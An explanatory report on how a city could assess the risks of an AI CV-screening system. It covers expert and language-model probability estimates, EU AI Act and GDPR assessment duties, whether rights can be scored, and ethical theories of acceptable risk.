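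Most of the 421 respondents had heard of the survey through its organisers' newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to something like human extinction. The group still underestimated both revenue and biological risk, which suggests that how worried people are about AI is a poor guide to whether their forecasts will be too high or too low.

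Estimates also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported new answers to a question that LEAP first asked in summer 2025. The city should date every estimate in its register and ask the experts again after a major change of model.

### Language models as estimators

Nine experts are hard to recruit, so Murray and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Low estimates compound when a risk model multiplies them. For example, halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack cuts the total to an eighth. The human estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were sometimes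 more than ten times Claude's.

Nobody knows whether the model's estimates or the human experts' were closer to the truth. The model made some mistakes that the human panel as a whole avoided, such as estimating that an AI system able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less. The five characters it played also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This agreement is weak evidence because all the answers came from one model, so the city shouldn't count five such answers as five experts.

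AI systems built for forecasting do much better. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions about the near future. By July 2026 the best systems were roughly level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the human answers date from 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

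Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The firm has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it also cites contests with fresh human forecasts, in which professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus kept beating AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that many claims of parity rest on questions whose answers were already known, so a system may have found the answers in its searches.

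ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives the systems the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than that price and that none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it. On those questions, a system may be able to match superforecasters by doing little more than copying the price.

The city has no market price for its updates, but it can test an AI estimator's accuracy more easily than a person's. A language model can answer 300 test questions in an afternoon, and fatigue doesn't affect its answers. The questions should come from the city's unpublished files, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

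### Whether estimates without a track record are worthless

Sceptics can use this record to argue that an expert's probability deserves attention only if the expert has been right about similar events. Nobody has correctly predicted an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. In their view, skill on short-term questions doesn't carry over to catastrophes, and averaging unskilled guesses doesn't make them reliable, so a figure like 21.5% is worthless.

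Most questions in an AI risk assessment are about more ordinary events than AI catastrophes, on which nobody has a track record. The city will know within a year whether an update penalised career breaks, and can then score the experts' estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test, in which 76 people estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef and the researchers scored them afterwards. With a long enough record, an organiser can also correct a panel's bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes experts' forecasts alongside versions adjusted for their measured pessimism.

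In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how worried they were about long-term risks. This result can't show whether accurate forecasters are better at judging long-term risks, because nobody knows yet who is right about those.

Averaging experts' forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, and the tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's. But the sceptics are right that averaging can't cancel an error everyone shares. If most experts underestimate how fast AI will improve, asking 272 of them instead of 20 won't correct the error.

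The argument is weakest where it concludes that experts' estimates are worthless because the experts have no track record. Someone has to make the decision, and any decision relies on some probability. A city that buys the system without asking anyone has treated the chance of a bad update as small enough to ignore. That is also an estimate by someone without a track record, but it is unwritten and no one has given reasons for it. To be useful, an expert's estimate only has to be better than this implicit one.

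A decision often doesn't need an accurate probability. Suppose a daily check of the model's scores would prevent a loss of €400,000 if a bad update arrived. If the check costs €2,000 a year, it pays for itself when the chance of a bad update is above 0.5%. The three experts said 1%, 2% and 30%, so all of them should favour it. If the check costs €20,000, the break-even point is 5%, and only one expert's estimate is above it. The decision would then depend on how the city averages the estimates, because their arithmetic mean is 11% and their geometric mean is about 4%. The city would do better to ask the software company whether it plans to retrain the model than to settle the question by choosing a formula.

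The same applies to the Delphi study. We can't determine from it whether 21.5% should really be 5%. The difference doesn't matter to a government that would pay for better monitoring of AI incidents at a 1% chance of catastrophe, but it does matter to one that would ban a technology at 20% and allow it at 5%.

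## What legal advisers add, and whether rights can be scored

A panel of experts can tell the city how likely an update is to penalise career breaks, but a legal adviser has to say whether the city may use the system at all. The legal answer doesn't always depend on how likely the harm is.

### What the city asks its lawyer

The lawyer first has to work out which laws apply, and this often depends on technical facts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. It may apply to the city even though a recruiter makes every rejection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The city is therefore in a weaker legal position if recruiters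 miss 90% of the model's errors than if they miss 60%.

Some uses are illegal however low their risk rating. Suppose the software company offers an add-on that infers applicants' emotions from recorded video interviews. Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too. The add-on would be banned even if a test showed that it hardly ever misjudges anyone. Other bans do depend on an estimate of harm. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which the Act prohibits only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

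Many other uses interfere with a right but are lawful if the user can justify them. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The lawyer asks whether the measure serves the aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the interference that remains. Suppose the score saves recruiters one minute per application, or about 670 hours a year, but makes disabled applicants miss out on 40 interviews. If the software company can correct the scores and still save recruiters the same time, the biased version isn't necessary, and the lawyer doesn't have to weigh the hours saved against the lost interviews.

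EU employment law also forbids practices that look neutral but put people of a certain age at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practices are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This rule is relevant to the 5 wrongful rejections a year in the city's register. If 15% of applicants are over 55, four or more of the five people rejected would be over 55 by chance in only about 1 year in 450. The register's total doesn't show who the five people are, so the lawyer also needs to know their ages.

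### Risk to the city and risk to the applicants

The lawyer also estimates liability, meaning what the city may have to pay if someone sues it or a regulator fines it. Liability depends on whether people notice the harm, can prove it and can afford to sue, none of which affects how bad the harm is.

Most of the disabled applicants who between them lose 40 interviews a year to the bias will never find out. If one of them sues and wins, the bias might cost the city €10,000. If CVs leaked, the city would have to tell the applicants, and might then pay the €800,000 in compensation estimated earlier. The leak is 80 times worse on the city's accounts, but many applicants would rather have their CV leaked than lose an interview for a job they need.

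A safeguard can also reduce one kind of risk while increasing the other. If the city lets applicants read the summaries the model writes about them, they can correct errors in time, but more of them will discover grounds for a complaint. The harm to applicants falls, while the city's legal costs may rise. A single rating that combines both risks could make a good safeguard look like an added risk.

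Fines are also an unreliable guide to harm. The AI Act leaves each member state to decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. A city that can't be fined risks less by breaking the rules, but its applicants face the same harm. The register should therefore list harm to applicants and cost to the city separately, and a low legal cost should never reduce the rating for harm.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

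Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so both the software company and the city have duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (AI Act, Article 9) | The provider | Finding, estimating and reducing risks throughout the system's life |
| Exemption record (AI Act, Article 6) | A provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk | Written reasons before the system goes on the market |
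| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | An assessment of how the use may affect people's rights, before the first use |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data | An assessment of processing that is likely to be high-risk, before it starts |

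Under Article 9, the software company has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", a term the Act doesn't define. Technical standards may eventually make the duty more concrete. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, which covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. In February 2026 the draft was with the Commission and had not yet reached public enquiry.

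Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things like people's performance at work. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the software company can't claim the exemption. A product that only reformatted CVs would probably qualify, but one that summarised them would be harder to classify, because describing someone's experience as "thin" is an evaluation.

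The city must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment because it is a public body. An ordinary private employer using the same software to hire accountants would not have to. The city has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the software provider, but the provider's assessment won't show how the city's recruiters behave.

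These duties start later than the EU first planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by an international law firm, summarises the changes made in July:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities.

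Without the 2030 date, a system on the market before December 2027 would fall under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modified it later. If the city buys now, it may therefore have until 2030 to meet them. It shouldn't count on that, because the software company may replace the language model at any time, and the new version could be a substantial modification. The assessment is also supposed to inform the decision to use the system, so it would be odd to run it three years after that decision.

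The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces the Act), and update the information when it changes. The Commission also plans an online tool for completing the template, which will save time but may make it easier to answer without thinking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "inherently dangerous".

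### Why a data protection assessment isn't enough

The data protection impact assessment has existed since 2018, and the city must carry one out even if the AI Act's dates change. It covers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses to people and how the city will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing.

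In principle this assessment covers all rights, but assessors tend to look at the ones they know. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that, according to a May 2026 guidance note for EU-funded researchers, the categories of data protection law then obscure the reasoning about other rights. For example, the city's data protection officer might check how long the city keeps CVs and who can open them, and approve a system that stores its scores securely even though they are biased.

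Interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) support this. In slides on its study, FRA (2025) reports that the assessments it examined did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights, although awareness had grown somewhat since 2020. According to the law website BioDiritto, the same study found that assessments focus mainly on data protection, technical aspects and discrimination. The interviews covered only a handful of countries and took place before Article 27 required anyone to do an assessment, so they give little indication of how well organisations will do once they must.

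The city can combine the two assessments, which are meant to fit together under the AI Act. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, puts them in one form. Questions near the start cover whether the project uses a prohibited practice and whether less intrusive methods would achieve the same results. Asking these early is sensible, since a "yes" to either could make the other sixty pages unnecessary.

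### The Council of Europe and the US states

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the HUDERIA method in November 2024. The method is voluntary and covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The assessor first analyses the context to decide whether the system needs a full assessment, then consults those affected, rates the risks and plans how to reduce them. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Gasiola and colleagues cite HUDERIA to support treating probability as secondary when rights are at stake. For the city, HUDERIA is mostly useful as a second list of questions, because following it does not replace the Commission's template.

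US states have no equivalent of the Charter assessment, and their rules on hiring mostly concern discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell people when they use it, but it doesn't prescribe a risk assessment. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, treat an employer's anti-bias testing, including its quality and results, as relevant evidence when someone claims discrimination. A 2024 Colorado law would have required many deployers to complete impact assessments, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

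New York City law requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss lower scores for disabled applicants. An employer can therefore pass the audit and still break discrimination law.

### The argument that rights can't be scored

Both EU assessments involve rating risks to rights, and some legal scholars think this is a mistake. Gasiola and colleagues discuss work by Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. The case against scoring can be set out like this:

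1. A right is a boundary, which an organisation either respects or crosses.
2. Crossing a boundary has no size, so it has no place on a severity scale.
3. Even if it had a size, there is no common unit for comparing a loss of privacy with an unfair rejection.
4. Once a violation has a score, a low probability or a large benefit can cancel it out, which is what rights are meant to prevent.
5. So nobody should score risks to rights, and a lawyer should judge whether each use is lawful.

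European courts, however, treat interference with most rights as a matter of degree. To decide whether a limitation is proportionate, the Court of Justice examines how serious the interference is, and Gasiola and colleagues cite its ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, on the retention of communications data. A city that keeps rejected CVs for six months interferes less with the right to data protection than one that keeps them for ten years. The boundary view fits absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, much better, because courts don't consider whether a violation of them was proportionate.

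The city can rank harms to different rights even without a common unit for adding them up. It can say that losing an interview because of a disability is worse than having a CV stored for too long, without saying how many times worse. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that court decisions reveal such rankings, because a court that lets one right prevail over another shows which mattered more in that case. They also see the AI Act's list of high-risk uses as a ranking by the legislator.

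This works better within one right than across several. A court may put data protection above a company's freedom to do business in one case and do the opposite in the next because the facts differ, so a city can't look up which right ranks higher. Gasiola and colleagues also say that much of economics rests on the idea that rankings reflect underlying amounts. Plenty of economists would say that only the ranking can be observed and that there is no need to assume amounts behind it. If so, a city can learn from court decisions which of two harms is worse, but not how much worse.

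The worry about cancelling out is the most serious part of the argument. As discussed earlier, expected harm has this fault, but ranking by severity first removes most of it. Gasiola and colleagues say that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. But they let a system that could cause such harm move from the prohibited class to the high-risk class if the probability is very low, so the rule is not absolute. That exception is hard to avoid. Almost any system, including a city's email, has some tiny chance of seriously violating someone's rights, so a rule that accepted no such chance would prohibit almost all of them.

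Their other reply is that the AI Act already weighs risks to rights against a system's purpose. For example, the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical purposes, even though it interferes with a worker's privacy just as much as when it is used for other purposes. As they read the Act, the legislator considers the risk without regulation, the benefit of the use, how much a rule would reduce the risk, and what the rule would cost companies and regulators. The legislator then chooses the least restrictive risk class that keeps the risk acceptable once these factors are balanced.

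This is a convincing account of how legislators sort systems into classes, but it is riskier as a method for a city. The city benefits from faster hiring while the applicants bear the harm, and an official who weighs the two in one step can let the benefit lower the risk rating without anyone noticing. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) separates the steps. The assessor rates the effect on each right before considering competing interests, so a reader can see how large a harm the city accepted and for what benefit.

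The argument against scoring therefore rules out adding up rights, averaging them or pricing them, but not giving each right a rating on an ordered scale. These ratings help the city decide what to fix first and where it needs legal advice, as long as nobody mistakes a low rating for a finding that the use is lawful.

### Rating each right separately

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, turned this approach into a working method. The most recent version is the guidance note mentioned above, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). The Commission's research ethics team published it for applicants to EU research programmes, but it isn't official EU guidance. Rijo found that its web sources date from the first half of 2024 and that it doesn't mention the 2026 changes to the AI Act, so the city should use its method but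 get the dates from another source.

The assessor rates each right in the same way, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

1. Probability (how likely the harm is) and exposure (how many people it could reach) together give the likelihood.
2. Gravity (how bad the harm is) and effort (how hard it would be to overcome or reverse) together give the severity.
3. Likelihood and severity together give one overall level for that right.
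4. The assessor chooses safeguards and rates the right again.

The scale has four levels, described in words rather than numbers. In an interview with the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, Mantelero explained that there are four because people given three or five tend to choose the middle one. Removing the middle level forces assessors to choose but gives them no more evidence, so an assessor who knows nothing about a risk has to guess between "medium" and "high".

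Suppose the city rates its screening system's effect on the right to non-discrimination. It rates the probability of bias as medium, and the exposure as medium too, since disabled people send 2,000 of the 40,000 applications. It rates the gravity of a lost interview as high, and the effort needed to undo the harm as high, because it can correct the scores but not give back the jobs.

| Right | Feared harm | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
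|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Disabled applicants get lower scores and fewer interviews | Medium | High | High |
| Data protection | The model infers health conditions from CVs | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Freedom of expression | Applicants leave political activity off their CVs | Low | Low | Low |
| Effective remedy | Rejected applicants never learn enough to complain | High | High | High |

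If the city numbered the levels from 1 to 4, the average would be 2.25, or roughly medium. The method rightly doesn't allow this averaging, because it doesn't help disabled applicants that other people feel free to mention their politics. The city has to deal with the two high ratings separately.

Safeguards for one right can increase the risk to another. To check whether the scores are biased against disabled applicants, the city has to know who is disabled, which is sensitive information. Suppose that monthly checks lower the non-discrimination rating to medium but raise the data protection rating to high. The city has to reduce the new risk too, for example by replacing names with codes, restricting access and deleting the data after each check, because it can't offset one rating against the other. The July 2026 changes help by extending the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect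 bias, which used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. But Orrick notes that the use must be strictly necessary and that the user has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first.

The high rating for effective remedy is easier to reduce, since the city can tell applicants that it used a language model and show them the summary. If a high rating remained after every reasonable safeguard, the city would have to ask whether faster hiring justifies the interference. This is the same proportionality test as before, but the city would now have a written record of the interference it is trying to justify.

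Like other matrices, the method can give the same rating to quite different risks. Its four factors have four levels each, so they can combine in 256 ways, but there are only four overall ratings. For example, a harm that is likely but affects few people can get the same rating as one that is unlikely but could reach everyone. The city should keep the level of each factor, and the reason for it, beside the overall rating.

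Mantelero's group tested an earlier version of the model on four real cases in Catalonia. One was a system that supports decisions about staff, according to APDCAT, and the others came from education, cancer care and services for the elderly. Mantelero says the cases validate the model. They show that data protection officers can fill it in, but not that two teams would give the same system the same rating, or that the harms rated "high" later happened more often.

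### Choosing definitions that give a low rating

Any method of rating leaves the assessor with choices about what to count, and so with opportunities for the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. The city's biased scores show how much room there is. Each of these figures is correct, and all of them describe the same 40 interviews:

| What the assessor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications from anyone that lose an interview because of the bias | 0.1% |
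| Disabled people's applications that lose an interview because of it | 2% |
| Interviews that disabled people would otherwise have had, now lost | 20% |
| Chance that at least one disabled applicant loses an interview in a year | Nearly 100% |

A software company that wanted a low rating would report the first figure, and a campaigner would probably choose the third. Gasiola and colleagues add that an assessor who equates probability with observed frequency can keep the estimate at zero by collecting no data.

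The software company might also try to avoid having its system classified as high-risk. It could drop the numerical score, have the model sort applicants under the headings "strong match" and "other", and describe this as preparing material for a human decision. In December 2025 the EU's rights agency, FRA, warned that the Article 6(3) exemption could become a loophole. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which should prevent this attempt, but only if someone checks the company's written reasons for claiming the exemption.

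Gasiola and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how often risk hacking happens. New York City's hiring law gives a hint. It covers only tools that replace human discretion in hiring or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published bias audits for 18 of them. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, and some may have ignored the law or classified their tools so that it didn't apply. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and that is a good reason to make organisations record why they think a rule doesn't apply to them.

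The city can protect itself fairly easily by writing the definitions into the contract before anyone sees a result, and by having someone other than the software company choose them. For discrimination, comparing interview rates between groups is usually the most informative measure, because the size of the rest of the applicant pool doesn't dilute it.

### Legal privilege and candour

A written assessment can become evidence against the organisation that wrote it. If the city records a 20% chance that its model is biased against disabled applicants and then uses the model anyway, an applicant's lawyer could quote that estimate in court. An official who foresees this may write "possible accuracy issues" instead, or write nothing. The city may also ask a lawyer to commission the assessment, hoping to bring it under legal privilege, the rule that lets clients keep communications with their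 lawyers confidential.

Privilege covers less than many managers assume. In the United States, it protects legal advice but not the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. In the EU, the Commission's competition investigators may read advice from a company's in-house lawyers, while national rules on privilege vary. The city has to send the results of its rights assessment to the regulator, so it can't keep that document secret by involving a lawyer.

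It could still end up with two documents, a frank memo in the lawyer's files and a bland form for the regulator. The recruiters most need to know which CVs the model misjudges, but they would probably see only the form.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often fear of litigation weakens AI risk assessments. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and data breach investigators. It found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a final report at all, so that nothing damaging could come out in court. The interviews show that the practice exists and that professionals consider it common, but they can't show how often it happens. AI assessments may also differ, because a city writes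 them before any harm has happened, when a lawsuit is still a remote possibility.

Saying nothing is also a legal risk. Under rules like California's, an employer can support its defence by showing that it tested well for bias and responded promptly to the results. A city that never tested has little to show a judge. An entry that reads "20% chance of bias; monthly checks started in March; scores corrected in April" is much less damaging than one that gives only the 20%.

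The city should probably keep the facts and the legal opinion separate from the start. Error rates, estimates of harm and safeguards belong in the register, where recruiters and the regulator can read them. The lawyer's view of who might sue, and how much the city would lose, can go in a confidential memo. The city needs to separate the two anyway, to keep its own legal costs out of the rating for harm to applicants.

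## What ethicists add, and how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the software company offers the city two versions of its screening system, and the lawyer finds both lawful. The slow version takes an extra day to process each application. The excluding version causes no delay, but it can't parse CVs that name no employer, so each year it excludes 200 suitable applicants who have always been self-employed. Each of them then takes 200 days longer to find similar work.

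If every application comes from a different person, applicants lose 40,000 days a year under both the slow version (40,000 people × 1 day) and the excluding version (200 people × 200 days). The expected harm is equal, yet many people would think the excluding version worse. An ethicist can help the city work out whether they are right, and why.

### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who agreed

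In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes a three-step method. The assessor first sorts the people concerned into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, though one person can have several roles. The assessor then looks for troubling combinations of roles. Finally, the assessor examines each person's balance of risk and benefit, the distribution across people, their rights, and who has power over whom. Hansson means this to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, which leaves such questions out.

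With the excluding version, self-employed applicants bear the risk, the city and all other applicants benefit, and the head of recruitment decides. No one present when the city chooses could lose a job because of it. With the slow version, every applicant bears the same small burden.

Consent matters too. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts risks that people mostly choose, such as eating fatty food, with societal risks that others tend to impose on them, such as a gas facility. The city's system is closer to the gas facility. Ticking a box that says "I agree to automated screening" is weak consent if there is no other way to apply. Consent would be stronger if applicants could choose a human reader without any disadvantage.

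The city still can't wait for everyone to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule of actual consent would let any resident stop anyone else from driving through town. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which favours the slow version. John Harsanyi had them assume an equal chance of being anyone. Each would then face a 1 in 200 chance of losing 200 days, which averages one day, so the two versions would tie again. The answer depends on what the imagined people know about the odds, so the thought experiment can't settle the city's choice.

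An ethicist can also ask whether the city should use such a system at all, a question that comparing two versions of it doesn't address. Mantelero's note on rights assessments includes the role AI should play in society among the questions that research projects using AI raise. Residents might want a person to read every application for a public job, even if a model made slightly fewer mistakes.

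### Maximising expected benefit

On one view, the city should choose the option with the highest expected benefit after subtracting expected harm. The case for this is strong, because it counts every applicant's lost day the same and doesn't let the city ignore a large group just because each member loses only a little. The view also handles trade-offs that other views struggle with. If the version that excludes the self-employed gave the other 39,800 applicants their answer two days sooner, they would gain 79,600 days in total, about twice what the self-employed would lose, so on this view the city should choose it.

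Critics reply that this adds up gains and losses as if one person had them all. It can be unfair to individuals, and it leaves no room for special caution about disasters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who minimises expected deaths would have to expose one person to a 90% chance of being killed rather than expose a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1.

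A defender can answer part of this by measuring harm better. If savings run out after 100 days and each later day is twice as bad, an excluded applicant loses the equivalent of 300 days, and the slow version does less harm overall. That is a good reason to measure hardship and not just days. But if the slow version took a day and a half, the totals would match again, and anyone who still objected to the excluding version would be objecting to how it distributes harm.

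### Claims against being put at risk

Other philosophers start from the individual. If people have a right not to be harmed, it seems they should also have some protection against others risking that harm. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a risk violates that right. If any risk does, nobody may drive a car. Nozick saw no credible basis for avoiding this with a cutoff below which risks don't count, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that any cutoff that ignored the benefits of an activity would be implausible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with allowing risks in return for a duty to compensate people.

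As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises his view, Hansson thinks imposing a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair exchange. I may put you at risk by driving if you may do the same to me, and more generally if the whole system of risk-taking is equitable and works to your advantage. This explains what is wrong with the version that excludes self-employed applicants better than a cutoff does. Those applicants bear the harm of a system that speeds up hiring for everyone else, and they get nothing comparable in return.

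Contractualism, a related view from T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right if the city could justify it to each person separately, so the action is judged by the strongest complaint any one person has. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, however many other people there were. By the same reasoning, two days saved for 39,800 people can't justify a loss of 200 days for one.

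Contractualists disagree about risk, because a complaint can be about the chance someone faced beforehand (*ex ante*) or about what happened to them (*ex post*). Rüger discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
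|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Randomly failing | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Predictably failing | 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

Someone who judges by outcomes would choose the paralysing vaccine over the other two, since the randomly failing one is practically certain to kill somebody. Frick thinks this is a mistake. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the randomly failing vaccine gives each child an expected 9.99. Every parent who cared only about their own child would pick it, and the doctors could afterwards tell each family that they had done what was best for that child. This argument is persuasive, and it explains how vaccination and road traffic can be acceptable although they kill people.

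Rüger objects that the argument makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving those hostages disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, any of the hostages could be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if the villain disfigures 25, so Frick's view implies that you should let the villain kill. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

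The city could exploit the same gap by avoiding tests, which would make the excluding version easier to justify. As long as nobody knows whom that version shuts out, every applicant faces the same 1 in 200 chance, and nobody's complaint beforehand is stronger than a complaint about one day's delay. Once a test shows that it shuts out the self-employed, each of them can complain about a 200-day delay. Frick can reply that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would take more effort than anyone could reasonably expect. Running a few hundred old CVs through the system takes little effort, so the city wouldn't have that excuse.

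Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they had to live under. Tomi Francis examines partial aggregation, the view that many fairly serious harms can outweigh one very serious harm, but trivial harms never can. This fits the city example well, because a day's delay is trivial and no number of such delays would justify shutting someone out for 200 days. If the slow version delayed everyone by 100 days, the comparison would be much closer, but a strict contractualist would still have to prefer the slow version.

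### Precaution when probabilities are unknown

So far we have assumed the city knows that the excluding version shuts out exactly 200 people. In practice, it might only have a test on a few dozen CVs that suggests a problem, and the number could be anywhere between 20 and 2,000. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that almost all real decisions are made under this kind of uncertainty. Even when experts give an exact probability, anyone who isn't fully convinced by it is still deciding under uncertainty.

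The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. As defined in the UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 and in EU law, it applies when there is reasonable scientific suspicion of a danger to health or the environment but no conclusive evidence. Authorities may then act against the danger, and often should. The best argument for the principle is that proof often comes only after the harm, so authorities who wait for it give the benefit of the doubt to whoever creates the risk. Jobs fall outside the legal definition, but the city can use the same reasoning to hold back the excluding version until it has tested more CVs.

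The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes pessimism, which means giving bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports, from precaution, which means avoiding options with bad worst cases. The Australian rule of choosing the higher rating when in doubt mixes the two by putting caution into the estimate. It would be cleaner to record the range the evidence supports in the register and be cautious when deciding.

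The main objection is to stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that these versions forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, if the city rejects the system, tired recruiters may go on missing good applicants. Defenders of the principle therefore have to say which possible harms deserve precaution. The legal definition does so only partly, because people disagree about when a suspicion is reasonable.

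*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests a more usable limit, which is that nobody should impose a risk of more harm than they could realistically repair. Suppose the city has enough staff to reread 50 applications a year before the posts are filled. It could correct 50 wrongful rejections but not 200, so the excluding version would fail even at the middle of the range. The limit doesn't require a probability, but it can be too strict. Taken literally, it might prevent a city from ever running buses.

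The views give the following advice, with the excluding version's faster answers left out:

| View | If the self-employed are known to be shut out | If it could be any 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | Tie | Tie |
| Strongest complaint beforehand | Slow version | Tie |
| Strongest complaint afterwards | Slow version | Slow version |
| Precaution, if the number shut out is uncertain | Slow version | Slow version |

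The excluding version isn't better on any of these views, so the city can choose the slow one without deciding which theory is true. That won't always be possible. If the excluding version saved other applicants two days each, it would be better on the first view, and the city would have to decide whether gains to many can justify a large loss to a few.

### How organisations set acceptable levels

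Some industries set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Engineers could not show by testing alone that a plane meets this limit, since the rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure. They have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the plane's parts, which is not possible for a language model.

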